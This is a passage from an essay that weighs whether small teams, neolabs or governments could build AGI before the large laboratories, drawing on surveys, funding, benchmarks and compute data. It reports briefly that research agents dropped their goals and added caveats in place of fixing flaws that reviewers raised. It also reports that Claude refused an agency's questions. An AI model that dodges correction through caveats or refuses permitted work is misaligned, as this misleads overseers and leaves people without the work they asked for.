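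The main ability Byrnes thinks language models lack is building new knowledge on other new knowledge. He imagines millions of them sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years with no outside data. He doubts that they would develop anything like science, whereas people went from stone tools to a global economy without outside help. A language model stores most of its knowledge in its weights, which normally stay fixed while it works, so anything new it learns has to fit into its notes and working text. He thinks that is enough space for a few new ideas, but not for a new field in which each idea depends on hundreds of others.

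GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which supports Byrnes on this point. Developers might get around the problem by training each new model on what its predecessor learned. Byrnes thinks this would eventually fail because each model would learn its predecessor's mistakes and build further mistakes on them. That danger is real where nobody can check the answers. But in mathematics and programming, laboratories can use a computer to discard most of the wrong answers before training, and they can let an AI run experiments and compare its ideas with the results.

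Language models have therefore gone further than one would expect from the argument, especially where answers are easy to check, but nobody has shown that they can build up knowledge indefinitely. Byrnes has not changed his mind. In July 2026 he added a note to his original argument, addressing the many small improvements that have made language models more efficient over the years. He argues that this pattern, to the extent it is real, comes from the models' dependence on data and computing power, so a brain-like AI wouldn't have to go through the same slow process.

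Timing also works against a small group. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050. The laboratories have until then to reach AGI with language models and whatever they add to them. If language models stall, a small group gets more time, but the main reason for expecting AGI soon also disappears. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for well over a century without finding its learning method, and the failure of language models wouldn't by itself bring them any closer. The best reason to expect faster progress in the coming decades is that researchers can now test an idea at the scale of the brain for the price of a house, but the laboratories' researchers can do that too.

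## What have small and secretive groups achieved so far?

In February 2026, Johan Land, a developer working alone, held the top verified score on a well-known reasoning test for a few days. Small teams have also trained some very efficient models. But there is no public record of a small group building the most capable general-purpose AI of its time since large language models became dominant. Nor is there any public record of criminals training a competitive model. The most impressive achievements mostly relied on a large company's models or a lot of money.

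### Counting AGI projects

Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tried in 2017 to list every active AGI project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists the 45 he found, in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum searched more widely for their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72. Fifty-three of these had about 15 full-time staff or fewer, and the smallest seemed to be one person's hobby. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two Swiss-based projects that simulated brains.

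The wider search also found 25 projects, most of them tiny, that had been active in 2017 but were missing from the first survey.

| Full-time staff (approximate) | Active in 2017 and found then | Active in 2017 but missed | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 13 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 to 15 | 12 | 9 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Over 50 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The first survey missed more than half of the smallest projects but none of the six largest. Many of the projects it missed weren't hiding, since they had a profile on GitHub, where programmers share code, or on Crunchbase, a database of companies. Among projects that don't hide, a careful search of public sources can apparently find nearly all the big ones but misses many of the small ones.

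Six of the missed projects had no public presence in 2017 and launched websites later. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that about six more were invisible in 2020. This is a poor estimate of the number of clandestine projects. Some of the first six may have been slow to make a website. More importantly, the method only counts projects that eventually go public, so it misses any team that failed quietly or is still hidden.

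Nine of the 72 projects had links to armed forces, mostly through grants for basic research. The researchers found no sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but they relied on public information and left secret military programmes out of their study.

OpenAI and DeepMind have since become leaders in the field, while the hobbyists and small companies on the list have produced nothing comparable that the public knows of. DeepMind also started small, with three founders in 2010, then raised money and was bought by Google in 2014. A small group with a good idea might grow in the same way, but it would no longer be small by the time it built AGI.

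The best-known language models by hobbyists came from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord in July 2020. They wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced that May. Within a year, members had trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on chips that Google lent them for free. A 20-billion-parameter model followed in February 2022, trained on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. Even with other people's hardware, the volunteers could not build a model as large as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They also worked in the open, which helped them find volunteers and chips.

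### The neolabs

Neolabs have few people but far more money than most of the projects in the surveys. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. That is nearly $800 million each on average, though a few have most of the money. Less than 35% (at most ten) had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often just a research demonstration.

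Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest example of a small team that is both rich and closed. It raised $1 billion within four months of its launch in June 2024. By early 2025 its valuation had grown more than sixfold, with no product or stated business model, and Google was reportedly supplying it with many AI chips, according to The Decoder. Nvidia made a further investment in July 2026 without disclosing the amount, which Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, put at $5 billion. This would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. The company still had no product and expected the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

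SSI hides its work unusually well for a company of that value. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, could publicly verify only two people there as former senior staff of the three biggest laboratories. But SSI gave Nvidia unusual access to its research before Nvidia agreed to the partnership, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. A team that wants billions of dollars will usually have to show somebody its work, and the people it shows may also work with its competitors, as Nvidia does by selling chips to nearly all of them.

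Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence (SSI) can say how good its research is. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will reach the frontier in April 2031, with a small chance that it will do so as early as November 2027. That median is the earliest of any company FutureSearch compared, but it still puts SSI years behind the leaders.

Sutskever helped make a breakthrough with cheap hardware in 2012, when he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network called AlexNet at the University of Toronto, using two gaming chips for less than a week. In a public competition, AlexNet's top five labels left out the correct one for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. This is one of the best precedents for a small group overtaking everybody else. But the three researchers weren't secretive, and they trained AlexNet on more than a million images that other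 people had collected and labelled. Google bought their company a few months later, and large companies were soon training much bigger networks of the same kind.

Sutskever seems to plan to use moderate computing power to look for a method, and then spend heavily on using it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that researchers don't need the very largest computers to test new ideas. When the Nvidia deal was announced, he said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". He would have little reason to raise $8 billion if he thought AGI would need only a few gaming chips. At late-2026 rental prices, $5 billion would pay for about five training runs the size of Grok 4's.

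SSI's fundraising is moderate evidence that its founders expect AGI to be expensive. They could also have accepted the money because investors were offering it, because good researchers are expensive, or because even an AGI that was cheap to train would need many chips to do a lot of work. The fundraising is weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because those who expect AGI to be cheap have less need to found a company that raises billions.

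### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small company rivalling much larger ones. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, in 2023. When its reasoning model R1 became famous in January 2025, it had roughly 200 employees, while OpenAI had thousands. Many people came to believe that DeepSeek had built a leading model for less than $6 million.

That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model that R1 is based on. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, and at an assumed rent of $2 an hour this comes to $5.6 million. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so the usual approximation gives

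$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

A group with 1,000 H100s could do that much in about 100 days, so the figure is credible as the cost of one training run. A small group could afford to repeat the run.

But DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Final runs made up between 10% and 23% of spending on research computing at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If V3's final run was a similar share of DeepSeek's spending on computing to develop the model, the total was between about $25 million and $60 million. That is about as much as a small group can spend, before paying any staff. Employing 150 people at $200,000 each would add $30 million a year.

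SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times the headline figure. This is an outside estimate, and it is not the cost of V3, because the same servers can train many models and also serve customers. The cost of developing V3 was probably between the two, but even the lower figures depend on the researchers having access to a large cluster whenever they needed one.

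DeepSeek later said that training R1 to reason added only $294,000 to the cost of V3. It released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview had shown that this kind of training could work, and OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of also having learned from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek is good evidence that about 200 people with plenty of chips can stay close behind the leaders. It is much weaker evidence that a dozen people with $50 million could do the same, and it doesn't show that either team could reach AGI first. DeepSeek also wasn't secretive. It published its methods and gave away its models, which is why so much is known about its costs.

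### Johan Land's system

Land needed no training run to do well on ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of puzzles in which coloured grids change according to an unstated rule. The solver sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. When the test came out in 2025, people found the puzzles much easier than AI systems did.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that uses several commercial models to make up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. In some attempts the models treat the grids as text, in some they treat them as pictures, and in others they write a program that transforms one grid into the next. Of the 29 attempts, 21 come from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If the early attempts mostly agree, the system skips the more expensive ones.

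Choosing between the answers is difficult because the models often make the same mistake on the hardest puzzles, so the right answer may appear only once or twice. Instead of simply taking the most common answer, Land gives three copies of GPT-5.2 the full reasoning behind every attempt. Each copy ranks its top two answers, or proposes a new one, and the system submits the two with the most points. On the public puzzles, this solved seven more test grids than majority voting did, and accounted for about 13% of the system's total cost.

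ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced on 3 February 2026 that Land's system had solved 72.9% of a set of puzzles he had never seen. The best entries from anyone else scored about 54%. Within days, Google passed him with a new version of Gemini that scored 84.6%.

This is a real achievement for one person. Land built the system over several months in late 2025, using AI tools to help write the code, and the official run cost $38.99 a puzzle, or about $4,700 for all 120. He submitted it in mid-December, so he had the leading system for longer than the public ranking shows, unless a laboratory already had a better one it hadn't released.

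GPT-5.2 could solve 52.9% of the puzzles by itself, at $1.90 each. Land's method added 20 percentage points at about 20 times the cost. It relied on the companies' models, and he expects its advantage over single models to shrink as those models improve. He published his code, but even if he had kept it secret, it would have given him only a short lead.

The score is also weak evidence of general ability. A puzzle has one short answer, so a system can make many attempts and compare them. That is harder to do with a year of scientific research or with running a company. Land tuned his system on ARC puzzles, and nobody has shown that the same setup would make the models 20 points better at most other jobs.

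### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, instead trained a very small network of her own. She reports in *Less is More* (2025) that her Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of the test Land used, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The model has 7 million parameters, less than 0.01% as many as most of the language models it beat, including DeepSeek's R1. Training it for the ARC puzzles takes about three days on four H100s, which would cost roughly $850 at November 2026 prices.

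The model gets more out of its few parameters by using them over and over. It keeps two sets of numbers while it works on a puzzle, $z_L$ for detailed working and $z_H$ for its overall view of the solution. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the updates in roughly this form:

$$z_L \leftarrow f(z_L,\; z_H + \text{embed}(x))$$

$$z_H \leftarrow f(z_H,\; z_L)$$

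Here $x$ is the puzzle, $\text{embed}(x)$ is the puzzle converted into numbers the network can use, and $f$ is the network, which has only two layers. The model repeats the first update several times, uses the second to revise its overall representation, and then returns to the first. This gives it many steps of calculation without adding weights to store or learn.

Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had 27 million parameters and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. It used two networks running at different speeds, a design inspired by the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced them with one network and got a better score, so imitating this feature of the brain was apparently unnecessary.

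The result shows that a tiny network can beat a huge one at a particular kind of reasoning, and that one person can afford to run the experiment. This gives some encouragement to people who expect a compact algorithm for AGI. But the Tiny Recursive Model is closer to a specialised puzzle-solving program than to a small AGI. It can't process language, and it trains on worked examples from the same puzzles it is tested on, while a language model handles those puzzles as one task among thousands.

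The tiny model's lead over language models was also brief. Land's system scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.40 a puzzle, with no tuning for that version of the test. The tiny model is still far cheaper to run, but nobody has yet turned it into a system that does well across many kinds of work.

### Can AI agents replace staff?

AI agents might let a small group do the work of a large one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle a complete research project. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer each question from scratch and write a paper. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for chips, and full access to the web. Researchers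 who had written the original papers graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The research team stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Beforehand, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

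The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They began with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent, even though they knew the papers weren't good enough. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went wrong in much the same way.

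Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, so bias probably doesn't explain the low scores. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may have better judgement.

These results are fairly encouraging for a small group. Its members could supply the ideas and decide which results to believe, while agents wrote the code and ran the experiments. At $3,000 per agent for six days, 50 agents would cost about $9 million a year, plus the chips for their experiments. That would be a large part of a $50 million budget, but the group wouldn't have to recruit 50 engineers who might talk about the project.

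Agents do even better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases of agents outperforming people at such narrow tasks, including making a small language model train faster. A group could give its agents many problems like that, but someone would still have to choose which are worth solving.

The leading laboratories' advantage in agents is hard to measure because they don't publish how many they use for their own research, but their hardware suggests how large it could be. If OpenAI had set aside 1% of its end-2025 chips for research agents, those agents would have had 17 times the total computing power of a group with 1,000 H100s. A laboratory also runs its own models at cost, while a small group has to pay the list price or make do with a model it can download.

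AI agents make a large staff less important and chips more important. A small group's best hope is that good judgement remains scarce, because ten excellent researchers can have as much of it as a large company. If future agents also have good judgement, a laboratory will be able to run the equivalent of thousands of excellent researchers at once, while a small group will be able to afford only a few dozen.

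## Are defence agencies and state programmes better placed?

A rich government could afford a training run far beyond a small group's budget. Renting the chips for a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would cost about $10 billion, roughly 1% of the Pentagon's yearly budget. Governments can also classify research, spy on rivals and put pressure on companies. But there is no public evidence that any government is training its own frontier model, and companies now own most of the computers suited to training one. If a government ends up with the first AGI, it will more likely have funded or taken over a laboratory than built the system itself.

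### Three ways for a government to get AGI

A government could build AGI itself, with public employees in charge of the research. Abu Dhabi's government did something similar on a smaller scale in 2023, when its Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. The training ran on chips rented from Amazon and took about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

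A government could instead pay companies to build AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would presumably do most of the work.

Or a government could wait until a company was close to AGI and then take control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the leading laboratories joining more or less voluntarily and a few hundred of their researchers moving to a secure site.

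If the government pays a company or takes one over, the company's researchers still build the system, so the people who build AGI may not be the ones who control it. An agency could also plausibly pay for a small secretive team, since nine of the 72 AGI projects in the 2020 survey had military links. But a team with enough public money to compete with the leading laboratories would have few people and a large budget.

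### Who owns the computers

Governments used to own the most powerful AI supercomputers. In 2019 the leading one was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by xAI, a company about two years old. Colossus had 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7x a year, and that of the leading public machines grew 1.9x. At these rates, the ratio of company to public performance among the leading machines grows about eightfold in six years.

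The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity and relies on public sources, so it would probably miss a classified military computer. A government can also use computers it doesn't own by renting them from a cloud company, just as a startup can. The figures are therefore good evidence that public laboratories have fallen behind, but weaker evidence of how much computing power a determined government could get.

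The US Department of Energy runs most of the country's big scientific computers. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, puts their combined speed at more than 4 zettaflops, or $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second, using about 230 megawatts of power. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could perform $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second at the end of 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Myshatyn counts low-precision operations, which chips can do several times faster than the 16-bit operations in the OpenAI figure.

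Comparing power is fairer. Colossus used about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, 230 megawatts would run about 153,000 chips, which is 9% of OpenAI's capacity. The newest chips do more with each watt, so the true share may be higher. The department would still have to stop all its other scientific computing for about 100 days to repeat Grok 4's training run.

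The Department of Energy's next supercomputers also depend on industry. It is building Lux with the chip designer AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and Nvidia, according to its *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026).

### Money and people

The largest public AI programme in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion for it. That month, Nvidia reportedly agreed to invest $5 billion in a single neolab, Safe Superintelligence.

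Other private plans are far larger. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners said they would spend $500 billion over four years on Stargate, a data-centre project, an average of $125 billion a year. They may not spend all of it, and much of the capacity will serve customers. But the Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for genesis mission* puts the entire annual budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science at only about $8 billion, and reports that most of the early Genesis money came out of the department's regular budget.

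Governments also struggle to compete for researchers. The main US civil-service pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, about 500 times as much. Private contractors run most of the Department of Energy's laboratories and can pay more than the civil service, but far less than the bonuses Altman described. Many leading researchers in the United States are also citizens of other countries, and a classified project would have to turn them away or vet them slowly.

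Recent cuts won't have helped the government recruit scientists. According to the American Institute of Physics, Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration had cancelled billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists" while asking the department to lead the Genesis Mission. But some researchers might accept lower pay in a war or a national emergency, as many physicists did in the 1940s. A government that took over a laboratory might also keep paying its staff at company rates.

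### What the Genesis Mission is for

The US government's Genesis Mission applies AI to science, and its published aims don't include building AGI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists projects on the causes of chronic disease, the electricity grid, new materials and data from space telescopes. In the military part of the mission, the Pentagon and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons want to use AI to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components, including large metal castings.

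The government also divides the money in a way that suits many separate projects better than one enormous model. Skinner (2026) reports that the Department of Energy chose 278 projects to share up to $5 billion. The average award is therefore at most about $18 million, which is a small group's budget. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four.

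Companies also supply some of the technology. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing credits and access to their AI models. So the programme will probably improve the government's use of AI without making it a rival to the companies.

More than 15 government agencies are connecting their data and laboratories to a shared platform that could help a later AGI project. Much of that data isn't on the public web. A government that took over a leading model could train it on decades of weapons tests, medical records and automated experiments. This might matter a lot if AGI needs scientific data that companies lack, though companies may get access to some of it as partners.

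### The Pentagon's dependence on suppliers

The Pentagon mostly buys access to AI rather than building it. Anthropic signed a contract worth $200 million in July 2025, and Google, OpenAI and xAI got similar deals that summer. At November 2026 rental prices, $200 million would pay for about a fifth of a training run the size of Grok 4's, so these contracts could not have paid for new frontier models.

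The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. These designations let it bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

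Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California threw out one designation and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

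The appeals court's reasons are good evidence of how much the military relies on companies' choices. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the Pentagon feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found this fear reasonable. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court also concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. A military with an equally good model of its own could have avoided the dispute by training it however it liked.

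On the other hand, the Pentagon felt able to do without Anthropic, presumably because it could buy from competitors, and set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all work involving the company. It depends on the industry more than on any one laboratory. Refusing to buy a company's model is much easier than making the company hand it over, so the case doesn't show that the government could take control of a laboratory that resisted.

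### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The US government has so far left the development of the most powerful systems to companies. On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

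Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its first task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force will not function as an AI research laboratory, despite its name.

The force's charter includes the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. This requirement would tell officials more about the laboratories, but a laboratory could build AGI without having any such incident to report.

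In November the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said AI development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", so the administration clearly sees AI development as a race, and it seems to expect companies to compete in it.

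### What is known about China

The Chinese government has more control over its companies, but the country's best-known models also come from firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, is mainly about spreading AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A national AI investment fund that started in 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

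The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence openly pursues AGI. It opened in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, who had returned from a professorship in Los Angeles. Zhu doubts that language models will lead to AGI and wants systems that need much less data. The institute could therefore find the kind of undiscovered method Byrnes has in mind, but it has not publicly produced anything that rivals the leading language models.

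China is also short of computers. It had about 15% of the computing performance in the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, while the United States had about 75%. Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their machines, though the researchers don't think this affected their coverage. A central project could pool the chips that Chinese companies own. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist China's intelligence services, so the Chinese government could probably take control of a laboratory faster than the US government could.

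### Hidden military sites

Some people suspect that a military already has, at a secret site, something better than the public models. No public evidence supports this. Chip statistics can't rule it out, since matching Grok 4's training in 100 days would take 145,000 H100s, less than 1% of the world's stock.

The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic in two courts over access to Claude is weak evidence against a secret American lead, because a department with a superior model of its own would have had less reason to fight. But government agencies often hide secret programmes from each other, so the officials in that dispute might not have known about one.

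### How often has the US government controlled major innovations?

Past innovations offer a starting point for estimating how likely a government is to control the first AGI. Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important technologies from 1886 to 2023 and recorded who controlled each one. He included technologies with very wide uses or with both civilian and military uses, as well as ambitious goals that scientists in a serious field had set and reached. A later exploratory study used his list to calculate a base rate for US government control.

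That study counts the government as controlling a technology if it could make at least half of the important decisions about its development and deployment. Joint projects with companies can qualify, but ordinary regulation doesn't. Some technologies had several developers, so the study counts them in fractions.

| Innovations | Cases | Controlled by the US government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
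| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costly | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

A costly innovation is one whose cost, as a share of the economy at the time, would be at least $1 billion today. AGI will probably be costly, so the study gives each costly case three times the weight of a cheaper one:

$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 4.7}{3 \times 8 + 19.5} = \frac{13.7}{43.5} \approx 31\%$$

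The study separately adjusts for politics. It assumes a ten-year cold war between the United States and China, followed by a period when 70% of years are peaceful. After weighting the two periods by when forecasters expected AGI, it gets 30%, or 20% if it assumes a more peaceful future. The 31% estimate adjusts the same data for AGI's cost instead, so none of these estimates accounts for both cost and politics.

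These numbers are all imprecise. There are only eight costly cases, so changing the verdict on one would move the 38% by more than 12 percentage points. The exact 95% confidence interval for three cases out of eight is about 9% to 76%, which includes the 24% for cheaper innovations. The data therefore can't show that cost makes a difference, although it makes sense that fewer private developers can afford expensive projects.

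Critics have also objected to how the study codes control. It gives the US government no credit for the aeroplane, because the Wright brothers worked privately, even though the government was the main customer of American aircraft makers during the Second World War. It gives none for decoding the human genome either, although the government started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. One critic pointed out that, by the same logic, AI could never count as government-controlled, because academics invented neural networks decades ago. (Even that example is debatable, since the US Navy paid for some of the early work.)

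The study argues that using cases that capture different steps is reasonable because nobody knows which step towards AGI will be crucial. This is fair, but the government's share still depends on what "control" means. The share is much higher if it means controlling the technology once it mattered militarily than if it means controlling the first working example, which makes the aeroplane a private invention. For AGI, controlling the first working example corresponds roughly to a government building it, and the other meaning to a government taking control late.

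The list has other weaknesses. It treats all of nanotechnology as one entry and a single technique for changing which hosts a virus can infect as another, and it omits the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The study also leaves out everything particular to AI today, including the companies' enormous lead in chips and researchers. That lead is a strong reason to put the chance of the US government building AGI itself far below 30%, but a much weaker reason to doubt a late takeover, because the government would then gain the companies' chips.

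### When a crash programme makes sense

A government might still overtake the companies if it spent enough. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that this is possible only once most of the remaining work is engineering. Before then, extra money can't supply the missing ideas. If the US government had spent 40% of GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because physicists didn't yet know enough to divide the work into manageable problems.

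Levin and Maas call the later stage a "runway". They say a problem has more "surface area" when more people can usefully work on different parts of it at once. As basic research reveals those parts, the surface area grows, until a government can turn money into progress fairly reliably. A state that notices this may start a crash programme immediately, because it will expect its rivals to notice too.

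They also allow that researchers might already have been on the runway in 2020 without knowing it, if making existing models larger was enough. They add that there might never be a runway, because one last cheap idea could suddenly turn existing technology into AGI. Byrnes's prediction is close to this second case, in which a state's money would help it much less.

The paper suggests six signs that the runway is near. The table compares them with the situation in late 2026.

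| Sign | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A clear list of remaining problems | Partly. Tests reveal gaps such as long-term memory, but researchers disagree about how to fill them |
| A known relationship between resources and results | Partly. Developers can predict how much better a larger model will predict text, but not how much compute AGI needs |
| Progress that depends on capital more than on rare ideas | Mostly, for language models |
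| Several promising approaches to try in parallel | Yes |
| Fast feedback from experiments | Yes in mathematics and programming, less so in medicine or business |
| Laboratories and governments behaving as if the end is near | Yes for laboratories, partly for governments |

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AI research had probably not yet reached the "runway", the stage at which a large, well-funded project could greatly speed up the development of AGI. Part of their evidence was that no AI laboratory had a multibillion-dollar annual budget, although several technology companies could have provided one. By that reasoning, the spending since then is substantial evidence that well-informed people think money can now buy progress towards AGI.

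They could be wrong about how close AGI is. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on an initiative aimed at something like AGI, and Levin and Maas think it misjudged how close the goal was. Companies can also justify huge data centres by selling today's models, whether or not AGI is close. The runway may exist only for work that computers can check. Late 2026 looks like the start of a runway, but the signs could be misleading.

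Private companies can fund an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, though Levin and Maas thought it would be beyond their means. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of the US economy a year at their peak, which Levin and Maas converted to about $80 billion a year. The same share of today's economy is around $125 billion, which is also the average yearly spending planned for Stargate. If AGI is now mostly an engineering problem, companies have started a crash programme to build it without waiting for a government.

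### What a national project would add

A government that started from scratch now would mostly be bidding for the same chips and engineers as the companies. It could gain more by merging the laboratories. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 4.5 million H100-equivalents between them, 2.6 times as much as OpenAI alone. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so pooling all of it would be worth

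$$\frac{\ln 2.6}{\ln 5} \approx 0.6 \text{ years}$$

or about seven months of normal growth. The laboratories would also stop duplicating experiments and could share their secrets. But seven months is little enough that a slow merger, with new managers, security checks and resignations, could use up the whole advantage.

Supporters of a national project also give reasons other than speed. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to letting a few very rich people control it. A single project could also end the race between American companies and might protect model weights better. Opponents reply that a government with sole control of AGI would be dangerously powerful. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that major technologies regularly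 prompt calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety and jobs. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that an openly announced American project would alarm China and invite sabotage.

### Taking control late

A government that takes over a laboratory late can avoid most of the cost of developing AGI, but it has to know when to act. Laboratories can have a finished model for months before they release it, so officials who follow only public releases might act too late. Government evaluators inside the laboratories would reduce this risk.

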